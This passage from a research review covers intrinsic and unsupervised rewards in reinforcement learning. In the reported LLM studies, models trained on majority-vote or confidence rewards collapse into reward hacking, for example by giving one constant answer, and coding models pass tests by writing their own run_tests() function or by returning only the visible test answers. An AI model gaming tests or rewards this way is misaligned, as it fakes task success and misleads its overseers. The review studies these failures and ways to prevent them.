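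A majority-vote reward depends only on final answers. Suppose the model solves a problem eight times and answers 12 five times, 10 twice and 7 once. The five solutions that end in 12 each get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, even if the correct answer is 10.

Most of these teams trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

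### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. With self-certainty as the only reward, its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy only slightly more, to 63.6% and 82.6%. On a programming test, the model rewarded for self-certainty scored 15.3%, compared with 8.5% for the model rewarded for correct answers.

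Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained the same model on the same problems with the same reward, and measured its accuracy every 20 steps. They also tried other models and an entropy reward:

| Model | Reward | Test | Accuracy at start | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 52.4% | 58.3% (step 20) | 45.4% |
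| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | GSM8K | 64.9% | 77.8% (step 20) | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Entropy | MATH500 | 58.7% | 74.8% (step 40) | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Entropy | MATH500 | 59.1% | 79.8% (step 60) | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 53.2% | 67.0% (step 80) | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 63.6% | 63.6% (start) | 49.6% |

The pattern is common but not universal. The model with extra mathematical training was still improving at step 80, while the "Instruct" model, which had already learned to follow instructions, only got worse.

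The early gain can also come from better formatting rather than better problem solving. Zhang and colleagues counted Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on MATH500 whether or not the model had put them in the required box. By step 20, answers in the wrong format had fallen from 67 to 3, but the count of correct answers had barely changed, from 291 to 289. By step 40, the number of correct answers had fallen to 235.

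Zhao and colleagues report no such decline for self-certainty, even after two passes through the problems, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear decline after about 1.4 passes. The two setups differed slightly, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

Performance falls more dramatically under majority voting. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems. Its average accuracy on three other competition sets roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. A model trained on correct answers kept improving. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained with majority voting.

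*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the broadest of these studies, compares five internal rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varies four training settings. (RLVR means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even combining the most stable settings only postponed the collapse to about step 1,000.

### What the models did instead

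After the collapse, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every problem. Always giving the same answer guarantees a unanimous vote, which earns the maximum reward.

Confidence rewards led to other kinds of drift. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an entropy reward, it ended up repeating a single character. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, models rewarded for the probability of the whole solution wrote very short solutions, while those trained on entropy rewards wrote repetitive text.

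Some failures look more like carelessness. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The original Qwen3-1.7B found the right remainder, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. At step 40 of training on an entropy reward, the model gave the right answer concisely. At step 80, it used a valid shortcut but added up the terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

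Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. These words tend to appear when the model is uncertain, so a reward for confidence discourages them. They did become less frequent during training, but this began while accuracy was still rising, so the drop in frequency alone is not enough evidence that losing them caused the later decline in accuracy.

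In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with very few problems, some wrong labels, or internal rewards. Models whose training reward quickly reached its maximum tended to give correct answers that their reasoning didn't support, which the researchers interpret as memorizing rather than learning.

### Why confidence stops tracking correctness

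An internal reward helps at first because models tend to be more confident when they are right. If a model's most common answer is usually correct, making that answer more common raises accuracy.

But the same process strengthens wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and a model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 10 in 35%, and something else in 25%. If training doubles the odds of the majority answer, 12 rises to 57% and 10 falls to 25%. A second doubling brings them to 73% and 16%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that the initial majority answer's share approaches 100%, provided it remains the majority answer and each update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result.

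*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also describes training on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. For 22 of them, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was right.

This explains why a model becomes more certain of its errors, but not why it stops giving correct answers. That requires the model to learn a way of raising the reward that doesn't depend on the problem, such as always giving the same answer or repeating a character.

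GRPO can also keep a confidence reward from losing its influence. Because it divides by the standard deviation, small differences in confidence between solutions can produce updates as large as big differences would. With majority voting, however, a unanimous group gives every solution the same reward and so produces no update. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why training on 30 problems did not collapse. The model's answers to each problem soon became unanimous, so it stopped learning.

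Freezing the source of the reward had opposite effects in two experiments. In one, Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add an extra, already-solved problem to its solutions, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. They did not see this exploit when the scorer changed along with the model.

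Shafayat and colleagues instead had the original model answer each problem several times, once before training, and kept the majority answer as a fixed label. This made training more stable, probably because a frozen label rewards only one answer to each problem, whereas a frozen scorer gives any text a score and the model can search for text that scores well. Giving the same answer to every problem would rarely match the labels.

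### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that majority-vote training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The number of training steps was the same, so longer training can't explain the difference.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

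zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to that problem, v is a tendency that all problems share, such as a general preference for one answer, and λ is the strength of v's effect. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, while v gets updates from all of them. Adding problems therefore slows the model's progress towards a separate answer for each one, which gives the shared tendency longer to grow.

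The shared tendency stops growing once the model is confident enough. With three votes per problem, this happens when the model gives its preferred answer about 79% of the time. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

N = 2.6/(λ²G)

where G is larger the further the model starts below that level of confidence. If it starts by giving its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is about 0.51. With λ = 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, the threshold is about 500 problems. Halving λ raises it to about 2,000.

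Ding then trained a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was less useful for forecasting, because predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why majority voting works as well as it does before that point. They compared how majority-vote rewards and correct-answer rewards would change five models. Averaged over many problems, the two changes pointed in nearly the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems, yet the majority-vote update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of those problems.

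This is possible because an update combines many problems, and errors that differ from problem to problem largely cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of the correct-answer rewards at random, the direction of the update stayed the same, but it changed greatly when they flipped the same share using one rule for every problem, based on solution length.

The two accounts are compatible, because scattered wrong votes do little damage, but a shared preference for one answer doesn't cancel out and can grow. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on correct answers still gave better results by the end of a run, even though the two methods' individual updates matched closely.

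### How far the maze comparison goes

The maze robot that circles past its exit and the language model that gives every problem the same answer both collect a reward without doing what their designers wanted. Both may have done the task well at an earlier checkpoint.

But the model earns its reward when it finishes a solution, and finishing doesn't cut off rewards from later problems. The break-even bonus therefore doesn't apply, and neither does the idea that the model delays success to collect more reward.

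Under majority voting, a model that solved every problem correctly every time would earn the maximum reward, but so would one that always gave the same answer. The model learns the constant answer because it is easier. This is closer to Metoyer's agents, which gave up a task that was still part of the best policy, than to a robot that earns more by circling than by leaving.

The two rewards also have opposite effects. A novelty reward keeps a robot looking for new places and usually shrinks with repetition, while a confidence reward makes a model's output less varied and can grow with repetition.

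Some of these models nearly meet the definition of goal abandonment. Earlier checkpoints solved more problems, and the comparison with correct-answer training suggests that the internal reward caused the decline. It is harder to show that a collapsed model can still do the task. The random tokens that Shafayat and colleagues saw could mean that training had damaged the skill.

Resuming training on correct answers would help settle this. Zhao and colleagues did so, but with a model that had not collapsed. One pass with self-certainty followed by one with correct answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers. Training on an internal reward can evidently be a useful first stage if it stops before the model collapses.

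### When does reward hacking begin?

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how the training recipe affects the onset of reward hacking. Their models earned reward for writing programs that passed tests, so the reward was a flawed external check rather than an internal signal. In one version, the instructions said a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program, but the model could write that function itself. In another, the model could see some of the tests and write a program that returned only the answers to those tests.

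The team recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They defined hacking as beginning at the first step where at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that threshold sooner. Sampling more attempts per problem could make hacking begin earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the exploit by chance. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Runs with the same recipe could also differ.

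SimHack, the team's simulator, tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem correctly, hack it or do something else. At each step, it draws attempts from these probabilities and updates them, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict when hacking would begin for eight new recipes with the larger one. The typical prediction was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe.

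They then used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The models also wrote 4.7% more correct programs without hacking, but this comparison covers only the period before hacking began.

A stopping point safe for one recipe may therefore be too late for another. Stopping just before onset is also risky, since almost half of the attempts could already be hacks. Developers could instead stop well before the earliest onsets the simulator predicts.

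In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, seven models trained on internal rewards with deliberately aggressive settings collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Because the timing varies so much, a short run without a decline is weak evidence that a reward is safe. The Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math model that was still improving at step 80 might have declined later.

Early stopping can still work if developers have correct answers to some problems. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their training problems, about 174, and used them to decide when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so this small sample was enough to choose a checkpoint close to the best one. They could not have found that checkpoint from the majority-vote reward alone, because the reward was higher after the collapse.

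## Which intrinsic rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

An added reward gives the maze robot no reason to stay in the maze if the robot later loses that reward. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one family of added rewards never changes which policies are best for a task. Novelty and curiosity bonuses fall outside that family, but Grant Forbes and colleagues have since found ways to correct them so that they also leave the best policies unchanged.

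### Why the added reward cancels out

The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. In a maze, this could be minus the number of steps to the exit. For moving from s to s′, the agent gets an added reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F to any task reward leaves the best policies the same. To see why, add up the discounted rewards for three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

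Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy then gets the same addition, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no other reward for single moves, apart from a rescaling of the task reward, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Other rewards can still leave it unchanged in particular environments.

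When an episode ends, no later step cancels the last potential, so terminal states must have a potential of zero. In the earlier maze with a pit one step away, the exit is worth 0.86 without a step penalty. If the designer gives the pit a potential of 2, jumping in adds 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 to the robot's return, and the pit becomes the better choice. If the pit and the exit both have a potential of zero, the exit is better again.

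Time limits raise the same problem, since the robot could gain by standing somewhere with a high potential when time runs out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) therefore also sets the potential to zero at the time limit.

### A loop of three states

Suppose that a robot can go from A to B to C, and from C either leave the maze for +1 or return to A. To encourage progress, the designer could pay a plain bonus of 0.1 for each of the first two moves. Alternatively, the designer could give A, B and C potentials of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the moves earn:

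| Move | With the plain bonus | With the potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| B to C | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| C to A | 0 | −0.2 |
| C to exit | 1 | 0.8 |

With the plain bonus, going straight from A to the exit is worth 1.18 and looping forever is worth 6.70. With the potential-based reward, these values are 0.98 and 0, the same as if the designer had added nothing.

A lap that starts at C loses about 0.006, and repeating it forever loses 0.2 in total. Leaving from C also loses 0.2, so the loss doesn't favor either choice.

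### Why novelty bonuses don't fit

The theorem assumes that each state has a fixed score. A count bonus shrinks with each visit and an RND bonus shrinks as its network trains, so the same move earns different amounts depending on what the robot did before. These bonuses are also never negative, so they never cancel the reward the robot has already collected.

Potentials can change during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko in which each move uses the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives. A designer could also base a potential on the agent's whole history. According to Bahrpeyma, Lidayan and colleagues proved that this eventually brings the task return as close as desired to the best possible, if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. One such potential is the number of different cells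 the robot has entered. But these results require the designer to build a new reward, and they don't make an existing curiosity bonus safe.

### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, start from the observation that any bonus is already a difference of the right kind. If Uₜ is the discounted sum of bonuses from step t onwards, then the bonus at step t is

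Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

This is a potential-based reward with potential −Uₜ. The designer doesn't need to know Uₜ, because the software only has to give the agent Fₜ. Only the right potential at the end of the episode is missing.

Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), supplies it by paying the bonus as usual until the last of the episode's N steps. On that step, the agent gets no new bonus and instead receives

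F′ = −[F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ]

The divisions by γ make up for discounting, since a late deduction would otherwise count for less than an early bonus. Suppose the maze robot earns a bonus of 0.02 per step, enough to make circling worthwhile without a correction. If it leaves on its 15th step, it has collected 0.28 and loses 0.30. If it circles until a limit of 200 steps, it has collected 3.98 and loses 12.8. In both cases, the discounted bonuses and deduction add up to zero.

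The proof applies at any point in the episode. Each future bonus will be canceled by its own deduction, which leaves only the deduction for bonuses the robot has already collected. Its next action can't change that amount.

PBIM drops the assumption that the bonus depends only on the current move, so the bonus can depend on the agent's entire training history, as ICM and RND bonuses do. PBIM requires that episodes end and that the bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, which rules out most empowerment bonuses.

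Because of the large final penalty, an agent may learn early in training that places near the end of an episode are bad, including the exit of a maze. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalized version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. The adjusted bonuses then average about zero, and so does the final penalty.

### Taking the bonus back sooner

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, drops the requirement to wait until the end. The corrected bonus at step t is

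F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) Fᵢ m(t, i)

The sum covers every step i up to and including t, and m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that is taken back at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and a bonus can't be taken back before the agent gets it. Taking back each bonus immediately leaves no bonus, and taking them all back at the end of the episode gives PBIM. If the robot gets a bonus of 0.02 and it is taken back ten steps later, the robot loses 0.022.

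The main result is that GRM and potential-based shaping are equivalent. Forbes and colleagues prove that every GRM reward has a matching potential, and that GRM can reproduce every potential-based reward that satisfies their condition for leaving the best policies unchanged. Like PBIM, GRM requires that episodes end and that bonuses don't depend on later actions.

If the delay is short, the agent may soon learn that the bonus is worthless and stop exploring, but if it is long, the agent may keep pursuing the bonus after it should have stopped.

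Forbes and colleagues compared delays on DoorKey-8x8 using a count bonus of β/n, where n is the number of visits to a state in the current episode. By their formula, waiting one step before continuing to the goal is worthwhile if β/(n + 1) is more than 1 − γ, the same break-even condition as before. In their strongest setting, with β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting is worthwhile if the agent has visited its current state at most three times.

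In that setting, agents with the plain bonus took 62 steps per episode by the end of training, compared with 51 for normalized PBIM and 38 for a ten-step delay. Agents with no bonus or with unnormalized PBIM never learned the task. These comparisons seem to rest on one training run per method, so luck could explain some of the differences. But the best policy was the same with each correction, so the agent with normalized PBIM had evidently not found it, since it took more steps than the agent with the delay. Agents with corrected bonuses also failed to stay near the goal on the FourRooms map.

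### The cliff walk

In an experiment in Forbes and colleagues' first paper, a bonus stopped agents from learning an easy task. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. The squares between the two corners are a cliff. Reaching the goal earns 100, falling off the cliff earns −100, and any other move earns −1. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls off the cliff or hits a time limit. The shortest route takes 13 moves: up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down again.

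The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. They trained for 4,000 episodes with γ = 0.99. At first all their actions were random, and the share of random actions then fell gradually to 10%. Forbes and colleagues ran each of four versions ten times:

| Added reward | Result after 4,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| None | Learned the shortest route |
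| RND | Did not reach the goal |
| PBIM, not normalized | Did not reach the goal |
| PBIM, normalized | Same average task return as with no added reward |

The task didn't need a bonus. Forbes and colleagues wanted to test whether PBIM could protect an agent from an unhelpful one, so they chose settings that stopped the RND bonus from fading. Normalized PBIM protected its agents, but agents trained with unnormalized PBIM failed just as the RND agents did, even though both versions have the same guarantee.

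The second paper repeats the experiment with 5,000 episodes and reduces random actions to 10% after 180 episodes instead of 2,250. Agents without a bonus learned the best route in about 500 episodes. RND agents were the slowest, but they earned about as much as the others by around episode 4,000. The original experiment stopped at that point, so its RND agents might also have learned to reach the goal with more training. The bonus may have delayed learning rather than made wandering the best policy. In either case, the original RND agents had not abandoned the goal, since they had never learned to reach it.

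When Forbes and colleagues tested the final policies without random actions, only agents with no bonus or with a one-step GRM delay consistently took the 13-move route. Agents with the other corrections sometimes took longer.

The papers' results also differ on a longer cliff with 50 columns. In the first paper, normalized PBIM agents earned significantly more during training than agents without a bonus, but in the second paper they earned less.

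### Changing only the harmful bonuses

The later method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if it would reverse how actions rank under the task's reward alone (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*). It therefore doesn't have to cancel out all of the agent's intrinsic reward.

The method relies on the agent's estimates of its future rewards. V_ext and V_int are the task return and intrinsic return that it expects from its current policy. Q_ext is the task return it expects if it takes a particular action first and then follows that policy. The difference in total reward between the agent's usual behavior and this action is

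X = (V_ext + V_int) − (Q_ext + F + γV_int(s′))

ADOPS adds the following correction to the bonus F:

- min(0, X − ε) if Q_ext is less than V_ext, where ε is a tiny positive number;
- max(0, X) otherwise.

Suppose the maze robot is at the exit and its policy is to leave, so V_ext is 1. Stepping back and then leaving would earn 0.98 from the task. If stepping back also earns a bonus of 0.05 and there are no other bonuses, the total is 1.03, which is more than the robot gets by leaving. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.02, so leaving is slightly better again. It wouldn't change a bonus of 0.01, because stepping back would then be worth only 0.99.

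ADOPS drops the assumptions that episodes end and that the bonus doesn't depend on later actions. It also lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which PBIM and GRM can't. But its proof assumes accurate estimates and a training algorithm that doesn't settle on an "unstable" policy.

The maze robot shows why the stability assumption matters. If it always circles, receiving 0.02 per step, its expected total reward is 2. ADOPS raises the value of leaving from 1 to 2, which only makes the two choices equal. But if the robot sometimes leaves, V_ext rises and ADOPS makes circling the worse choice. The guarantee therefore depends on the robot trying the exit often enough to learn that circling is worse.

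Forbes and colleagues tested all three methods on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an RND bonus. PBIM agents never scored a point because they almost immediately learned to stand still. PBIM subtracts the bonuses at the end of an episode, which can last 4,500 steps. At that length, with γ = 0.99, it multiplies the earliest bonuses by more than 10¹⁹ before subtracting them. GRM with a one-step delay avoided such large penalties but still scored significantly less than plain RND.

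ADOPS did better than the earlier corrections. All three versions of ADOPS also scored higher on average than plain RND, but only one difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). That version introduced the correction gradually because the agent's estimates are poor early in training. Since three versions were compared, one significant result is only modest evidence that ADOPS improves on an uncorrected bonus.

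### When a safe reward still prevents learning

These proofs compare policies by their total reward, but a training algorithm must find a good policy by learning from individual steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured the difference in 160 training runs of PPO agents, ten per setting. The agents trained for 3 million steps on two MiniGrid tasks. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates the agent from the goal. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no task reward. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch of squares.

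The researchers compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal with potentials based on the shortest open path. They also tried a plain bonus for getting closer in a straight line, with no charge for moving away. The table gives the average success rate over training, with the number of runs that never learned in brackets:

| Task and view | No added reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
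|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not tested |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not tested |

All 20 agents with the plain bonus failed, going in loops in almost every test episode. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth between two squares earns about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The straight-line potential uses the same distances but subtracts the reward when the agent moves away, and most agents trained with it learned.

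The potential-based rewards all leave the best policy essentially unchanged, but they had very different effects. (Khabibullaev and Dandekar don't set the potential to zero at the time limit, but after 324 steps discounting reduces the leftover potential to at most 4% of its largest value.) The shortest-path potential helped on LavaCrossing, where agents without it often failed to find the opening. The straight-line potential significantly slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view.

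The added reward also led agents into the lava. With the larger view, agents that received it died in 53% of episodes during the first 500,000 steps, compared with 22.5% for agents without it. The rule that terminal states must have a potential of zero helps to explain this. The potentials were negative everywhere else, so halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned an immediate added reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding bring the same discounted added reward, so lava is never the better choice, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal has not yet learned this.

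The three failed runs with the shortest-path potential are harder to explain. These agents looped until time ran out in almost every episode. Their undiscounted return was 2.51 to 2.77 for a timed-out episode, but only 2.11 to 2.14 for a successful one. When potentials are negative, a potential-based reward gives agents a small bonus for standing still, which adds up over a long episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised all the nonterminal potentials by 1, which turned this bonus into a small penalty, but two of ten agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

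These rewards measured distance to the goal, not novelty, and the researchers calculated them from a map the agents couldn't see. They are therefore a more direct test of the theorem than of corrected curiosity bonuses. But Metoyer's reset agents failed in a similar way with an intrinsic reward, even though solving the task was still part of their best policy.

Bahrpeyma describes an older proof by Wiewiora that, for simple Q-learning, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates. This helps explain why learning can vary so much, since the potential changes where learning starts and bad initial estimates can take a long time to correct.

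Müller and Kudenko show that this can happen even with a perfect potential. In a 25-by-25 grid, they set the potential of each state to the best return possible from there, so that the best actions earned 0 and all others earned less. Agents whose estimates started at 0 quickly learned a good route, but those that started at −1 or 1 did not learn the best route within 100,000 steps. At −1, almost any action the agent tries turns out better than expected, so it keeps repeating poor ones. At 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times.

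## Does limiting, filtering or separating the intrinsic reward keep an agent on its task?

Training may not find the best policy even when a correction provably leaves that policy unchanged. Other researchers have tried more direct remedies, mostly without such a proof. They adjust the weight of the bonus during training, reward only what the agent can learn from, train a separate policy for the task, or check new experience before the agent learns from it.

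### Adjusting the weight

Designers usually pick one value of the intrinsic coefficient β by hand and keep it for the whole of training, although *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the right balance may vary between tasks, states and stages of training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the training software set the balance. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), maximizes the combined return under a constraint:

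maximize J_ext+int(π) subject to J_ext(π) = max J_ext

Here J is the expected return of a policy π, so the agent may collect bonuses only if it still earns as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that best return in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. The policy that receives bonuses trains on

(1 + α) r_ext + β r_int

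and the software adjusts the multiplier α, which can't be negative, by

α ← α − k [J_ext(mixed policy) − J_ext(task policy)]

where k is a step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. If it earns more, α falls, at most until the bonus is back at its original weight.

For the maze robot, the multiplier raises the break-even bonus from (1 − γ)R to (1 + α)(1 − γ)R. With γ = 0.99, an exit reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.05 per step, leaving is better than staying when α is above 4.

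Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small world where the agent earned +1 for each step at a spot near the top. Objects in a corridor at the bottom moved to random places in every episode, so they kept supplying an RND bonus. Over five runs, agents with plain RND did worse than agents with no bonus, and EIPO agents did best. The multiplier fell for about half a million steps, leveled off as the agents found the task reward, and then rose. (By the exact rule, α shouldn't move while both policies earn nothing, so the early fall presumably reflects occasional successes or errors in the estimates.)

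They then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. Plain RND had a 49% chance of beating an agent without a bonus, and EIPO had a 65% chance. These figures show how often a method wins, not by how much. On the games where RND helps, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than that of the best RND variant, but the difference was well within the margin of error. EIPO therefore seems to remove much of the harm RND does on easy games while keeping its benefit on hard ones.

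However, the standard depends on how good the task policy is. If that policy hasn't learned to reach the exit, the comparison won't lead the software to reduce the bonus. EIPO also still needed some tuning. Its gains were less consistent when ICM replaced RND and the settings stayed the same.

### Fading the bonus to zero

A simpler method is to reduce β on a fixed schedule. Suppose the maze robot's bonus starts at 0.1 per step and falls in a straight line to zero over a million steps. It stays above the break-even level of 0.01 for the first 900,000 steps, so a robot that finds the exit early has a reason to circle for most of that time. The same schedule leaves a robot that hasn't found the exit after a million steps with no bonus to help it.

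*Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) reports that the intrinsic reward can decay too quickly or too slowly in a MiniGrid task with twelve rooms. With a decay rate of 0.000001, the reward became very small before the agent had found any goal, and the agent sometimes learned nothing useful. At half that rate, the reward stayed large for too long and could slow learning.

Fading can also remove a bonus that is still useful after the agent has begun to score. Forbes and colleagues found that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with a fading bonus did well early but later fell behind agents that kept a corrected bonus. They suspected that the fading agents did well early because the bonus's coefficient, β, passed through better values as it fell to zero. In support of this, agents with the corrected bonus learned faster when they started with half the usual β.

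In the Atari experiments, fading the RND bonus worked better than keeping it constant, but EIPO had a 59% chance of beating the faded version. EIPO's multiplier on the task reward rose over time in most games and fell in some. In *Carnival*, the score jumped when the multiplier fell late in training, which gave the bonus more relative weight, so a schedule that only reduces the bonus would have been wrong for that game.

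A schedule can also respond to the agent's experience. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a decay based on recent intrinsic returns. It ignores older returns because the large bonuses at the start of training could distort the calculation.

### Rewarding what the agent can learn

If an unpredictable source such as the noisy TV supplies the bonus, designers can change what earns it. Schmidhuber's original idea was to reward learning progress, which later researchers found hard to measure. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, estimate it with two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other, g, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

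r_int = g(o, a) − ln(error)

where o is the observation, a is the action and "error" is the mean squared error of the current prediction. If the expected error was 0.08 and is now 0.04, the agent earns ln 2, or 0.69. If a TV shows random pictures, the error stays about the same after each update, so the bonus averages about zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise and the model, an idealized version of this bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information. They also describe the bonus as rising with information gain, but their theorem proves only that it is at least a fixed multiple of the gain.

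In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to about zero for both after around 150 steps. A bonus designed to subtract predictable noise took about 400 steps to do the same. A bonus based on how different the images looked kept favoring the random digits.

The method has a cost when there is no noise. Hou and colleagues measured how much of its possible range of positions and speeds a simulated car explored in a sparse-reward task, with rewards at only three randomly placed points. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers:

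| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| ICM-style curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced performance least with learning progress, but its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is small, given that there were only five runs and their results varied so much.

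In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when it entered a new region after about 20 million steps. No preset schedule would have raised the bonus at that point. But because the bonus depends on how much is left to learn, an agent in a large, learnable world may have a reason to keep exploring for a long time. With β = 1, reducing the prediction error by 1% earns about 0.01, which is the maze robot's break-even bonus.

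### Curiosity traps in a T-maze

*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) tested a different filter in mazes with a task. The agent, a simulated duck, started at the foot of a T-shaped maze. The nearby left exit gave a reward of 1. The right exit, which was farther away and behind an obstacle, gave 0 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 5. In half of the experiments, the walls near the left exit were "curiosity traps" that changed color at random at every step.

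Some agents earned a bonus for prediction error, which random colors keep supplying. Others earned a bonus for what Tinker and colleagues call hidden-state curiosity:

r_int = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )
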